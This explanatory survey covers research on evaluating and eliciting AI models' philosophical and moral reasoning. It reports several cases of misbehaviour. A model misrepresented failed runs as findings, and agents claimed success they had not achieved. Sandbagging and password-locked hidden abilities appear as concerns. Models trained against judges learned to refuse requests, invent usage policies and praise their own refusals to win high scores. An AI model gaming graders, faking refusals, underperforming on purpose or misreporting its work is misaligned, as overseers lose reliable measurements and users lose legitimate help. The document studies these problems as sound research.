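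One definition of a game was an activity done for fun, and everyone accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Everyone also rejected the claim that a rural family's nearest neighbours, two miles away, don't live close by, because what counts as close depends on the place. But when a model offered children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, four of the five people said that it isn't a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, partly on the authority of developmental psychologists and game theorists. The people mostly gave short intuitive verdicts, such as "classic!", and admitted doubt more often than Opus 4.5 did.

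Opus 4.5 was too lenient, but it agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people averaged 0.27, and pairs of a person and the model averaged 0.33. Its verdicts are therefore some guide to which counterexamples are better, but Drucker and Mahowald treat its acceptance rates as upper limits on what people would accept.

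Opus 4.5 also judged the 50-round version, where the definitions became longer without getting much better:

| | At the start | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Share of counterexamples accepted | 48% | 9% |

Opus 4.5's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then stopped rising. This suggests that better definitions don't fully explain the falling acceptance rate, even though a perfect definition would have no counterexamples. Across all 50 rounds, Opus 4.5 accepted only 21% of the counterexamples in its sample, so about four in five revisions probably addressed problems that it did not think were real. Many of the later definitions read like lists of special cases, despite the instructions.

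Showing the models all the earlier rounds did not help. In the runs with Opus 4.5, some definitions also repeatedly reversed earlier changes. For *expert*, the requirement to understand principles, as well as know things, appeared and disappeared about four times per run. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality, in which case correcting for this bias might improve the results.

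The experiment doesn't show that people would do better, because nobody played the same game for 50 rounds without a model. Philosophers have improved their accounts of concepts such as causation, but it took them many years. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. The method has a more lasting problem, which is that repeated criticism and revision only improve a text if the critic's objections are mostly sound.

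### Grading the reasoning and not the verdict

Most tests of moral reasoning evaluate the model's conclusions. All but one of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested models' verdicts on moral cases, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often the opinion of crowd workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

Snoswell and colleagues think this is a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity. Combining many people's opinions doesn't produce a correct answer either. Different ways of combining them give different results, and the combined opinions can contradict one another, as they do with Condorcet's three voters. Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes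 are understandable. Without the acceptable range, a model could get full marks for defending a monstrous verdict well.

*MoReBench* (2025) puts part of this into practice. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, from whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about these dilemmas, at least 20 for each, and a second expert reviewed each list. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response scores 100 if it meets every positively weighted criterion and no negatively weighted ones, and 0 if it does the reverse.

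Small, specific criteria are easier to apply than a general standard. When two experts independently checked whether responses met the criteria, their agreement was 0.75, compared with an average of 0.27 among Drucker and Mahowald's raters on the same scale. A cheap judge model could therefore do most of the marking. But whoever writes the criteria must now make the difficult decision about which considerations matter and how much.

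The researchers also tested whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, six experts wrote reasoning of low, medium and high quality for a randomly assigned conclusion, and five other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The scores separated the three levels of quality. High-quality reasoning averaged 0.53 out of 1 for the first conclusion and 0.55 for the opposite one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that a grader can assess moral reasoning without first deciding which answer is right.

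A weakness of this scoring is that a model can beat skilled philosophers by mentioning more considerations, whether or not it weighs them well. The philosophers were trying to write well but got only a little over half marks, presumably because nobody covers 20 or more points in about 500 words. Nearly 39% of the criteria are about identifying relevant considerations, and 24% are about explaining how they fit together.

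A second version of the score, MoReBench-Hard, corrects for length by dividing a model's average score by the average length of its responses in thousands of characters. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters drops to 30, below a model that scores 40 with 1,000. This discourages padding but may penalize length too heavily. The experts' own 500-word texts, at roughly 3,000 characters, would lose about two-thirds of their marks.

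*MoReBench* reports that neither model size nor scores on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted how well models reasoned about the dilemmas, whereas the ranking of models on LMCA was similar to their ranking on general tests. Producing moral reasoning may be more separate from general ability than judging arguments is. But the *MoReBench* scores may also reflect how thorough or brief a model tends to be, which has little to do with how well it reasons. The main scores are based on models' chains of thought, and some companies let researchers see only a summary of these.

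Nearly all such tests have two further problems. None of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey checked whether the reasons a model gave were what led it to its verdict. Almost all the tests also describe a case whose author has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A real adviser also has to notice that there is a moral problem.

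### Reasoning or output format?

When models are tested on written work, a difference in presentation can also be mistaken for a difference in ability. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on the main ethical theories. Models had to supply the conclusion from the premises in one version of the task, and the premises from the conclusion in the other. One argument starts from the claim that it isn't irrational to refuse a machine that would guarantee lifelong pleasure but cut off contact with reality. Its conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing valuable in itself.

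A judge model compared the answers with a reference version and calculated F1, a score that combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models scored only between 0.39 and 0.51. Kierans and colleagues read the chain of thought of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the model often lost marks for reasons unrelated to its reasoning. The instructions asked for every conclusion the premises support, but the reference usually contained only one. A model that lists four conclusions, including the right one, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is only 0.4. If the reference conclusion was "deception and promise-breaking are wrong" and the model listed the two halves separately, the judge might match neither and give it 0.

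Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions. The most effective change was to tell models how many premises to supply:

| Model | Gain in F1 | F1 with original instructions | F1 when told the number of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

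A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most models. Asking for exactly one conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200. With the best instructions for each, the five models in the follow-up scored between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores are inflated because Kierans and colleagues chose the instructions after seeing the results. When they gave every model the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 and GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09, mostly because it was better at finding conclusions. Format therefore explains much of why scores were low, but perhaps not all the differences between models.

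Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the scores for finding conclusions, and often raised them. Kierans and colleagues infer that models had already learned these well-known arguments in training. That may be right, but the models were still given the premises, and a good reasoner should be able to work out a conclusion from its premises alone. Testing models on arguments written after their training would help distinguish the two explanations. No human experts have taken the test, so no one knows what a good score is.

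### Research with nobody to mark each step

Research projects are a harder test, because a model must decide for itself what to try and what the results mean. Cooper and colleagues cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026, which found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Public anecdotes suggested that the same agents were exceptionally strong on problems where they could easily try many approaches and check whether each one helped.

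Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that needed judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

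In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' responses so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The numbers were correct, but GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted them. AI safety researchers constantly have to judge what results are evidence of, with no way to look up the answer.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another round of tests, from November. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

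This preference makes it harder for a model to improve its work by criticising it, because the model is unlikely to revise a draft it already rates as best. In the test based on LMCA, model B may also overrate model A's critiques if the two are the same model or close relatives, so it would help to compare scores from several judges built by different companies.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a new way of training models that would match the gains from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of those gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The researchers could check any claim of success against a measured result, whereas a reader of an essay on free will can only assess its argument.

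### What philosophers make of model-written philosophy

Philosophers who know or suspect that a model wrote a text may judge it differently, and the obvious remedy is to hide the source from them. Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees who suspect illicit AI use to pause their review, because the suspicion may unduly lower their opinion of the paper.

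The LMCA ratings come close to a blind assessment of this kind, and Cooper and colleagues found the model-written critiques disproportionately weak. But the model-written critiques in the 2025 version came from models of 2025 or earlier, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* points out that some of the weak ones are critiques that judge models tend to overrate. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how good the best model-written philosophy is now.

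Seven of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey used a "moral Turing test", in which people compare moral reasoning by humans and models without knowing which is which. Several found that, in particular settings, people rated the models' reasoning at least as highly as the humans'. These ratings measure how good the reasoning seems. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, counterexamples that a capable model judged to be good often failed to convince philosophers, and lay readers could be as lenient as the model.

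Experts will judge longer work in the *AI Philosophy Competition*. Entrants submit essays that are mainly AI-generated, with a report on how they made them, and the judges include the philosophers David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr. The winning essays should give some idea of what models can do with skilled human guidance. But the judges will know that every entry is mostly a model's work. To compare the essays with human philosophy, the organisers would need to mix in essays by people and hide who wrote each one.

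Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers should consider who wrote a text because authorship is evidence of quality. They have more reason to take a text seriously if a respected colleague struggled to find the right words than if the colleague merely approved what a model wrote. Since nobody can check every argument in full, this is a good reason to consider authorship when deciding what to read, but a poor one for revealing the author to someone whose job is to check the argument.

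Kaufman argues more radically, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, that it matters where philosophical ideas come from. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to a science that accumulates truths, because it expresses a particular person's outlook and depends on conversation with others. Enthusiasts often compare philosophy with medicine, where an effective cancer treatment would be welcome however researchers had found it. Kaufman rejects the comparison because philosophy's central disputes have continued for millennia and refuted theories keep returning. If he is right, a blind test hides part of what makes philosophy valuable.

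One commenter replied that philosophy looks unproductive only because the questions it settles stop being counted as philosophy, as happened with the question of whether matter is made of atoms. Another, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate a different kind of result, such as knowing which arguments fail and which problems each theory faces. On this view, much of philosophy consists of trying objections to a claim, or variants of a theory, until one works. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this, and compares it to how AI systems have proved theorems by persistently trying standard techniques.

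The comparison leaves out the role of proof checkers, which can identify which of a thousand attempts has succeeded, so the mathematicians' systems can stop there. In the counterexample game, models easily produced objections, but the judge model accepted nearly twice as many as the philosophers did. A system that searches through philosophical arguments in the same way needs a much better judge, or a person to read many bad objections.

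## How is a model's full ability drawn out when there are no answers to train on?

Claude Opus 4 wrote down the fact that refutes the critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument, but then didn't use it and overrated the critique. Elicitation aims to close this kind of gap between what a model can do and what it does. In mathematics, developers can reward a model for every right answer, but for conceptual questions they have to rely on better instructions, a small supply of expert ratings, or the consistency of the model's own judgements.

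### Lacking an ability or not showing it

Carlsmith divides the problem of getting AI systems to do good philosophy into two parts. *Capability* means being good at the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. *Disposition* means being inclined to do that kind of philosophy. For example, a model that has learned to please its users might know the best objection to a user's argument and praise the argument anyway. Teaching this model more philosophy wouldn't help, because it already has the capability and lacks the disposition.

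Carlsmith thinks disposition is a harder problem than capability. He expects the capability to develop eventually without special effort, because a superintelligent system would know how people reason about ethics. But he adds that if people want help from earlier systems, as they may, it could be worth training the capability deliberately.

He also suggests why philosophy might be harder to elicit than other conceptual work. Developers can have a model practise on short-range forecasts or on safety assessments of systems that pose little danger, but there are no such practice cases for philosophy, especially ethics. If the right way of doing ethics is specific to humans, a model is also less likely to learn it while training on other subjects.

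It is hard even to know whether a model has abilities it hasn't shown. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from 2024, notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's hidden abilities long after its release. It describes testing elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because researchers know the ability is there, they can check whether a method uncovers it.

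Nobody has this knowledge about an ordinary model. In mathematics, a tester who finds that a new prompt raises a model's score from 60% to 80% learns that the old prompt didn't draw out the model's full ability. On a philosophical question, the new prompt may just produce a different answer, and the tester can't look up which answer is better. LMCA's expert ratings make such comparisons possible, but only for the arguments in the dataset.

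Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this as a particular worry when misaligned models do safety research or supervise other models.

### Better prompts

The easiest way to elicit an ability is to write a more careful prompt. Cooper and colleagues ranked 42 models in 2025 using a simple prompt that contained the position, the critique, a short guide to what overall scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean, and a request to think step by step. It did not include the full rubric or any rated examples. They found that rated examples could make models reason much more thoroughly, which prevented some but not all mistakes like Opus 4's.

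Testers can also ask for the same rating several times and take the average. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 grade short stories out of 100, and its scores for the same story typically varied by 4 to 5 points. Averaging reduces this kind of variation, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

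How well a prompt works is partly a matter of luck. Ye and Benton built judge models by giving a small model either a written rubric or a few fully graded examples. Two prompts based on the same expert feedback could differ noticeably in how closely the judge followed the expert, so they generated 10 or 20 prompts and kept the best three. Finding those three took 800 expert grades in one experiment and 960 in the other, so choosing a prompt this way can require more expert work than writing it.

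### Longer thinking

Many recent models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning at length before they respond. This has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested whether it also helps models judge arguments, using ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair thinking and the other not. The table gives each model's ranking error, where lower is better.

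| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

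Thinking helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. On average it reduced the error by only about 0.001, while the margin of error on each figure is about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because they believe that longer reasoning can improve the ratings. Their best guess is that companies train the thinking mode mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

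The test compared only ordinary written reasoning with a longer, specially trained kind, because the prompt told every model to think step by step. It also can't show whether training on mathematics and code makes a model better at philosophy overall. Each Claude and Gemini pair was the same model with thinking switched on and off, so if training had improved its judgement in general, both scores would have risen and the difference between them would have stayed the same.

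More recent results are more favourable to reasoning, but they come from a different comparison. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares ratings that models gave immediately with ratings they gave after a chain of thought. The chain of thought reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050 (23%) and that of Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller model, from 0.108 to 0.100 (8%). The test was small, had no published margins of error, and doesn't show whether long thinking is better than a few paragraphs of reasoning. The scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index don't show this either, because Cooper and colleagues ran all the models at maximum effort.

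On more general tasks, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that reasoning brought most Qwen3 models' ratings of responses closer to a stronger model's. The exception was the smallest model, which often skipped the reasoning even when it was switched on. Reasoning made much less difference after the researchers trained the models on the stronger model's ratings. Training on examples can therefore provide some of the same gains as reasoning.

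### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tried this with LMCA by training Qwen 3.6-27B to give a single digit from 0 to 9 straight after reading the position and the critique. The training left out expert reasoning because LMCA contains few written explanations, and experts find it much harder to write out good reasoning than to give a rating.

A language model assigns a probability to each digit before it writes one. If *p*ₖ is the probability of digit *k*, the model's rating is the weighted average Σ *k* *p*ₖ. This rating is the same every time, so there is no need to ask repeatedly and average the results.

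For each critique, the training target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. Let μ be that rating, converted to the scale from 0 to 9, and let σ be the width of the curve. The target probability for digit *k* is

*q*ₖ = exp(−(*k* − μ)²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(*j* − μ)²/2σ²)

and training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose the expert's rating corresponds to 6 and the width is 1. The target then gives about 40% to the digit 6, 24% each to 5 and 7, and 5% each to 4 and 8. The penalty is large for a model that favours 1 but small for one that favours 7, which is reasonable because the expert might have given a 7 on another day.

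The loss above becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to 6. It would be simpler to reward the model whenever its average is close to 6, but that would also reward a model that gives 50% to 3 and 50% to 9, which treats the critique as either poor or perfect and never as fairly good.

The team divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways and trained a separate copy of the model on each training set, changing only a small set of added weights. All five copies ranked the test critiques better than the untrained model did. They closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models wrote out their reasoning and the trained copies did not.

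Longer training helped further. The main experiments went through the training critiques three times. The team then took one of the five splits and went through the critiques 12 times:

| Ranking error on test critiques | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run trained on 262 critiques, down from 343 in the shorter one, because the team set some aside to check progress. By the end, the model's error on new critiques was less than half that of the untrained model, even though it had almost memorised the experts' ratings of the training critiques, which often makes a model worse on new examples. The result comes from one split of the data, so the gain on other splits could be smaller.

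The largest improvement was on bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated at 0.1 or below. The untrained model rated 29% of them at 0.9 or above, and the trained model rated none that high. For equally bad critiques written by people, the share fell from 10% to 0%. The trained model's ranking of the critiques also improved, which would not have happened if it had simply given everything lower ratings.

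A more serious possibility is that the model learned to recognise language models' writing style and mark it down. To test this, the team had the critiques reworded, and the trained model kept its advantage. On Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five splits, but on the split with longer training its error was nearly as low as in English.

These tests make it unlikely that the model relied on particular words or phrases, but it could still have relied on a pattern that translation preserves. For example, if weak critiques often list several vague worries and strong ones develop a single point, a model could learn to prefer critiques that develop a single point without checking whether the point is right.

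### Labels that predict one another

Researchers have also tried to train models without any human ratings. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) assume that a model has already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness from the text it was trained on, so further training only has to bring them out. They had a model label a set of statements as true or false, then trained it on its own labels.

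Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for labels that fit together. They illustrate it with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on tests of a program is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. Labelling 2 and 4 true and the others false respects this, and so does labelling 2 and 3 true. But someone who knows that honesty counts as more harmless than lying can guess that correct code counts as more harmless than cheating. The first set of labels is therefore more predictable. The method gives a set of labels the score

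*U* = α Σ ln *P*(label *i*, given all the other labels) − *I*

where *P* is the model's own probability, *I* is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. If the model could guess each of the four labels from the other three with 90% confidence, the sum would be 4 ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If it could do no better than 50%, the sum would be about −2.8. The penalty for contradictions matters because giving every statement the same label would also be very predictable.

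A thousand statements can be labelled in far too many ways to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises and usually rejects it if the score falls, and it becomes less likely to accept a lower score as the search goes on. It can also return to statements it has already labelled, which lets it correct early mistakes.

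Wen and colleagues compared models trained on these labels with models trained on labels from people or answer keys:

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (human judgements) |
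| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

People got only about 60% on the last task, so the method drew out an ability that training on human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with no human labels in its reward system. On average it did as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, but it was better at conversation and safety and worse at mathematics and code.

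Later work weakens these results as evidence for the method. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), found that much simpler methods did nearly as well on the same tasks. On the helpfulness task, showing the model a single example with a random label brought it within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The model apparently needed little more than a reminder of the task. When they ran the original program on that task, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They also point out that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task accidentally revealed some of the answers, because it grouped responses with the same correct label.

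The method also depends on the model identifying the right concept. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and used the method to pick out which poems were "better". It did no better than chance, because nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on data where the wrong concept is more obvious than the right one. The researchers took political statements from a fact-checking website and asked models whether each was accurate. With nearly every method, the labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In another test, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points.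 They did not test the full search by Wen and colleagues, but they included a method that needs less compute and labels examples about as accurately.

The same study mixed mathematics solutions with political value claims, which have no agreed answer. A good method should give confident judgments on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the values. The methods that learned without answers, or from much easier questions with answers, gave about equally confident judgments on both. This is a bad sign for philosophy, where a model's confidence would be one of the few clues to which answers to trust. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people would use such methods only when they had no answers to check against.

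On moral questions, several sets of labels could score well. A strict utilitarian's labels for a thousand moral claims would predict one another, and so would a strict Kantian's. The search would tend to settle on whichever system comes more readily to the model. Even consistency is hard to check thoroughly. UK AISI points out that for many questions a model has to discover which other questions are relevant. It adds that nobody knows whether consistency on a limited set of questions is enough to ensure consistency everywhere.

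### Ability or the raters' taste?

When a model improves after training on expert ratings, it may have started to use an ability it already had, or it may have learned what the experts like. The small amount of data used for the LMCA judge suggests that it already had the ability, because a few hundred ratings of arguments about many different subjects can't teach a model much philosophy.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that with two or three thousand examples, models trained on their own labels did almost as well as models trained on correct labels. With more than ten times as many examples, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, while training on the models' own labels mostly brought no further gain. Small training sets may therefore mainly bring out what a model already knows, while large ones also teach it something new.

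But a model can also learn a rater's taste from relatively few examples. A model trained on a few hundred pairs of poems in which the one about the sun always wins would probably learn to choose poems about the sun. It would do very well on new poems, reworded poems and poems in Mandarin without having become a better judge of poetry. The LMCA judge's success on new, reworded and translated critiques could therefore have either explanation, especially since one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques in the dataset.

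The judge may also have learned scoring rules that weren't in its prompt, which was adapted from the simple one from 2025 that leaves out most of the rubric. For example, the experts gave a very low score to a critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. An untrained model can't know this rule and might reasonably give such a critique 0.5. Some of the improvement could come from learning such rules, which helps the judge predict ratings but isn't better reasoning. An easy way to check how much would be to give the untrained model the full rubric and see how much of the trained model's advantage remains.

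Another check would be to compare the trained judge with philosophers who played no part in building LMCA. Cooper rated the critique about poverty and freedom much lower than the three other experts did. If training moves a model towards her rating and away from everyone else's in cases like this, it has taught the model her intuitions. If the trained model also agrees more with the outside philosophers, it has probably become a better judge.

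The distinction is less sharp if Carlsmith is right that parts of philosophy may have no single correct method, because the training is then meant to transfer some taste. Even so, one small research group's taste is a narrow sample of how people reason.

### Training a model to please the judge

Researchers could use a good judge to train other models. A model would write critiques, the judge would rate them, and training would make highly rated critiques more likely. This requires a much more reliable judge than rating a fixed set of texts does, because the model being trained can learn to write the kinds of critiques that the judge mistakenly rates highly.

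Even a small error rate in the judge can matter a lot in training. The trained LMCA judge rated none of the 58 bad model-written critiques 0.9 or higher, but a judge that rated 5% of bad critiques that highly would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting the same result. If the true rate is only 1%, a model that writes 200 bad critiques has about an 87% chance of producing at least one that the judge rates 0.9 or higher, and training would reward it for writing more like that one.

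Ye and Benton measured how quickly this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and a copy of the model being trained served as the judge. The expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps, while the judge's scores kept rising. Stopping when the expert's scores peaked gave 8% of the possible improvement in stories and 39% in research plans. The possible improvement was the gain from having the expert grade everything, which took on the order of 100,000 grades.

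They then paused training at intervals to collect new feedback from the expert and update the judge. Changing the judge's prompt recovered at most about 35% of the possible improvement, and for research plans it was no better than leaving the prompt alone. Judges prompted with graded examples were easier to exploit than judges with a written rubric. Retraining the judge on the expert's feedback recovered about 80% of the improvement for stories, using up to 20 times fewer expert grades, and all of it for research plans, using 10 times fewer.

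These savings may still leave too much work for human experts. The 80% result for stories took roughly 7,500 grades, more than three times the number of ratings in LMCA. At ten minutes each, those grades would take an expert about 1,250 hours. LMCA also consists mostly of scores, and judges trained only on the expert's scores were much easier to exploit than judges trained on its full written reasoning. Finally, the "expert" was a language model, so the experiment shows that the method can satisfy Claude, but not that it can produce research plans people would find good.

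Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings from 0 to 9, and used those judges to train other models. Judges that gave a score without reasoning were easy to exploit, even when they were given rubrics. The LMCA judge also gives a score without reasoning. A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of responses did not reliably predict how well it worked in training.

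Models trained by judges that reasoned first learned to get very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B itself by tricking it. They refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment praising the refusal. This worked even though the researchers had included a rule against attempts to manipulate the judge. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a popular benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model using the trick beat the benchmark's reference model about 90% of the time in creative writing and ranked above much stronger models.

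The reasoning judges also needed GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning for training, and were much less effective without it. For LMCA, human experts would have to supply the equivalent, which is the expensive work the single-digit method was designed to avoid. The LMCA judge's developers have not yet trained a model against it, and they expect exploitation of the judge to be a major challenge.

Developers usually find such tricks and change the reward to discourage them. UK AISI warns that this may remove the obvious tricks and leave the subtler ones. An invented usage policy in place of a poem is easy to spot. But if a model learned to write objections to utilitarianism containing a subtle mistake that the judge always misses, someone would have to find the mistake before correcting the judge.

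## Can evaluation hold up when models reason better than their evaluators?

People can often recognise good reasoning that they could not have produced, so evaluation doesn't have to fail as soon as a model reasons better than its evaluators. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. Some researchers hope to rely on this to supervise models that are better philosophers than any human. The main danger is that a model learns to produce bad reasoning that its evaluators mistake for good reasoning.

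### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade a generation of models on how well they do philosophy and developers train the models to get higher grades. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat better than their own, the models should end up somewhat better than most philosophers. Those models then grade the next generation, and so on.

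The graders are meant to reward skilled reasoning whether or not they agree with the conclusion. A philosopher who rejects utilitarianism should still give high marks to a model that defends it well. But a conclusion as bad as "the Earth is flat" is evidence that the reasoning went wrong somewhere. Like LMCA, the ladder is weakest when both sides accept an objection but weigh it differently.

At every rung, the graders must tell better reasoning from worse in models that are more capable than they are. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a bit surprising if this ability suddenly ran out, but concedes that it might. Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose each round of grading has a 95% chance of favouring better reasoning over reasoning that merely looks better. The chance that ten independent rounds all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Later graders might correct an earlier mistake,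 but they might also inherit it. If philosophers slightly overrate confident, technical prose, they will train models that also overrate it, and those models will reward it in their successors.

The models tested so far are not ready to replace the philosophers as graders. Claude Mythos 5.1 performed worse than experts on LMCA, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged counterexamples too leniently. A grader with these weaknesses would make the second rung less reliable than the first.

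Bentham's Bulldog would use convergence among separately trained models as a check. He expects that enough philosophical skill would reveal the truth of some moral theories, much as enough skill in biology reveals the truth of evolution. But biologists can also point to fossils and DNA, which do not depend on anyone's standards of good argument. Separately trained models might converge only because they learned from the same books and the same philosophers graded them.

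### Debate as help for a weaker judge

Evaluators can also get help from other models. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems to win. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that a judge who can't assess a whole argument can still assess the one step in dispute. For example, Claude Opus 4 might not have overrated the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument if an opponent had pointed out that the premise about Bertie only reports her belief.

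Two experiments tested whether debate helps people who start with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

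| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
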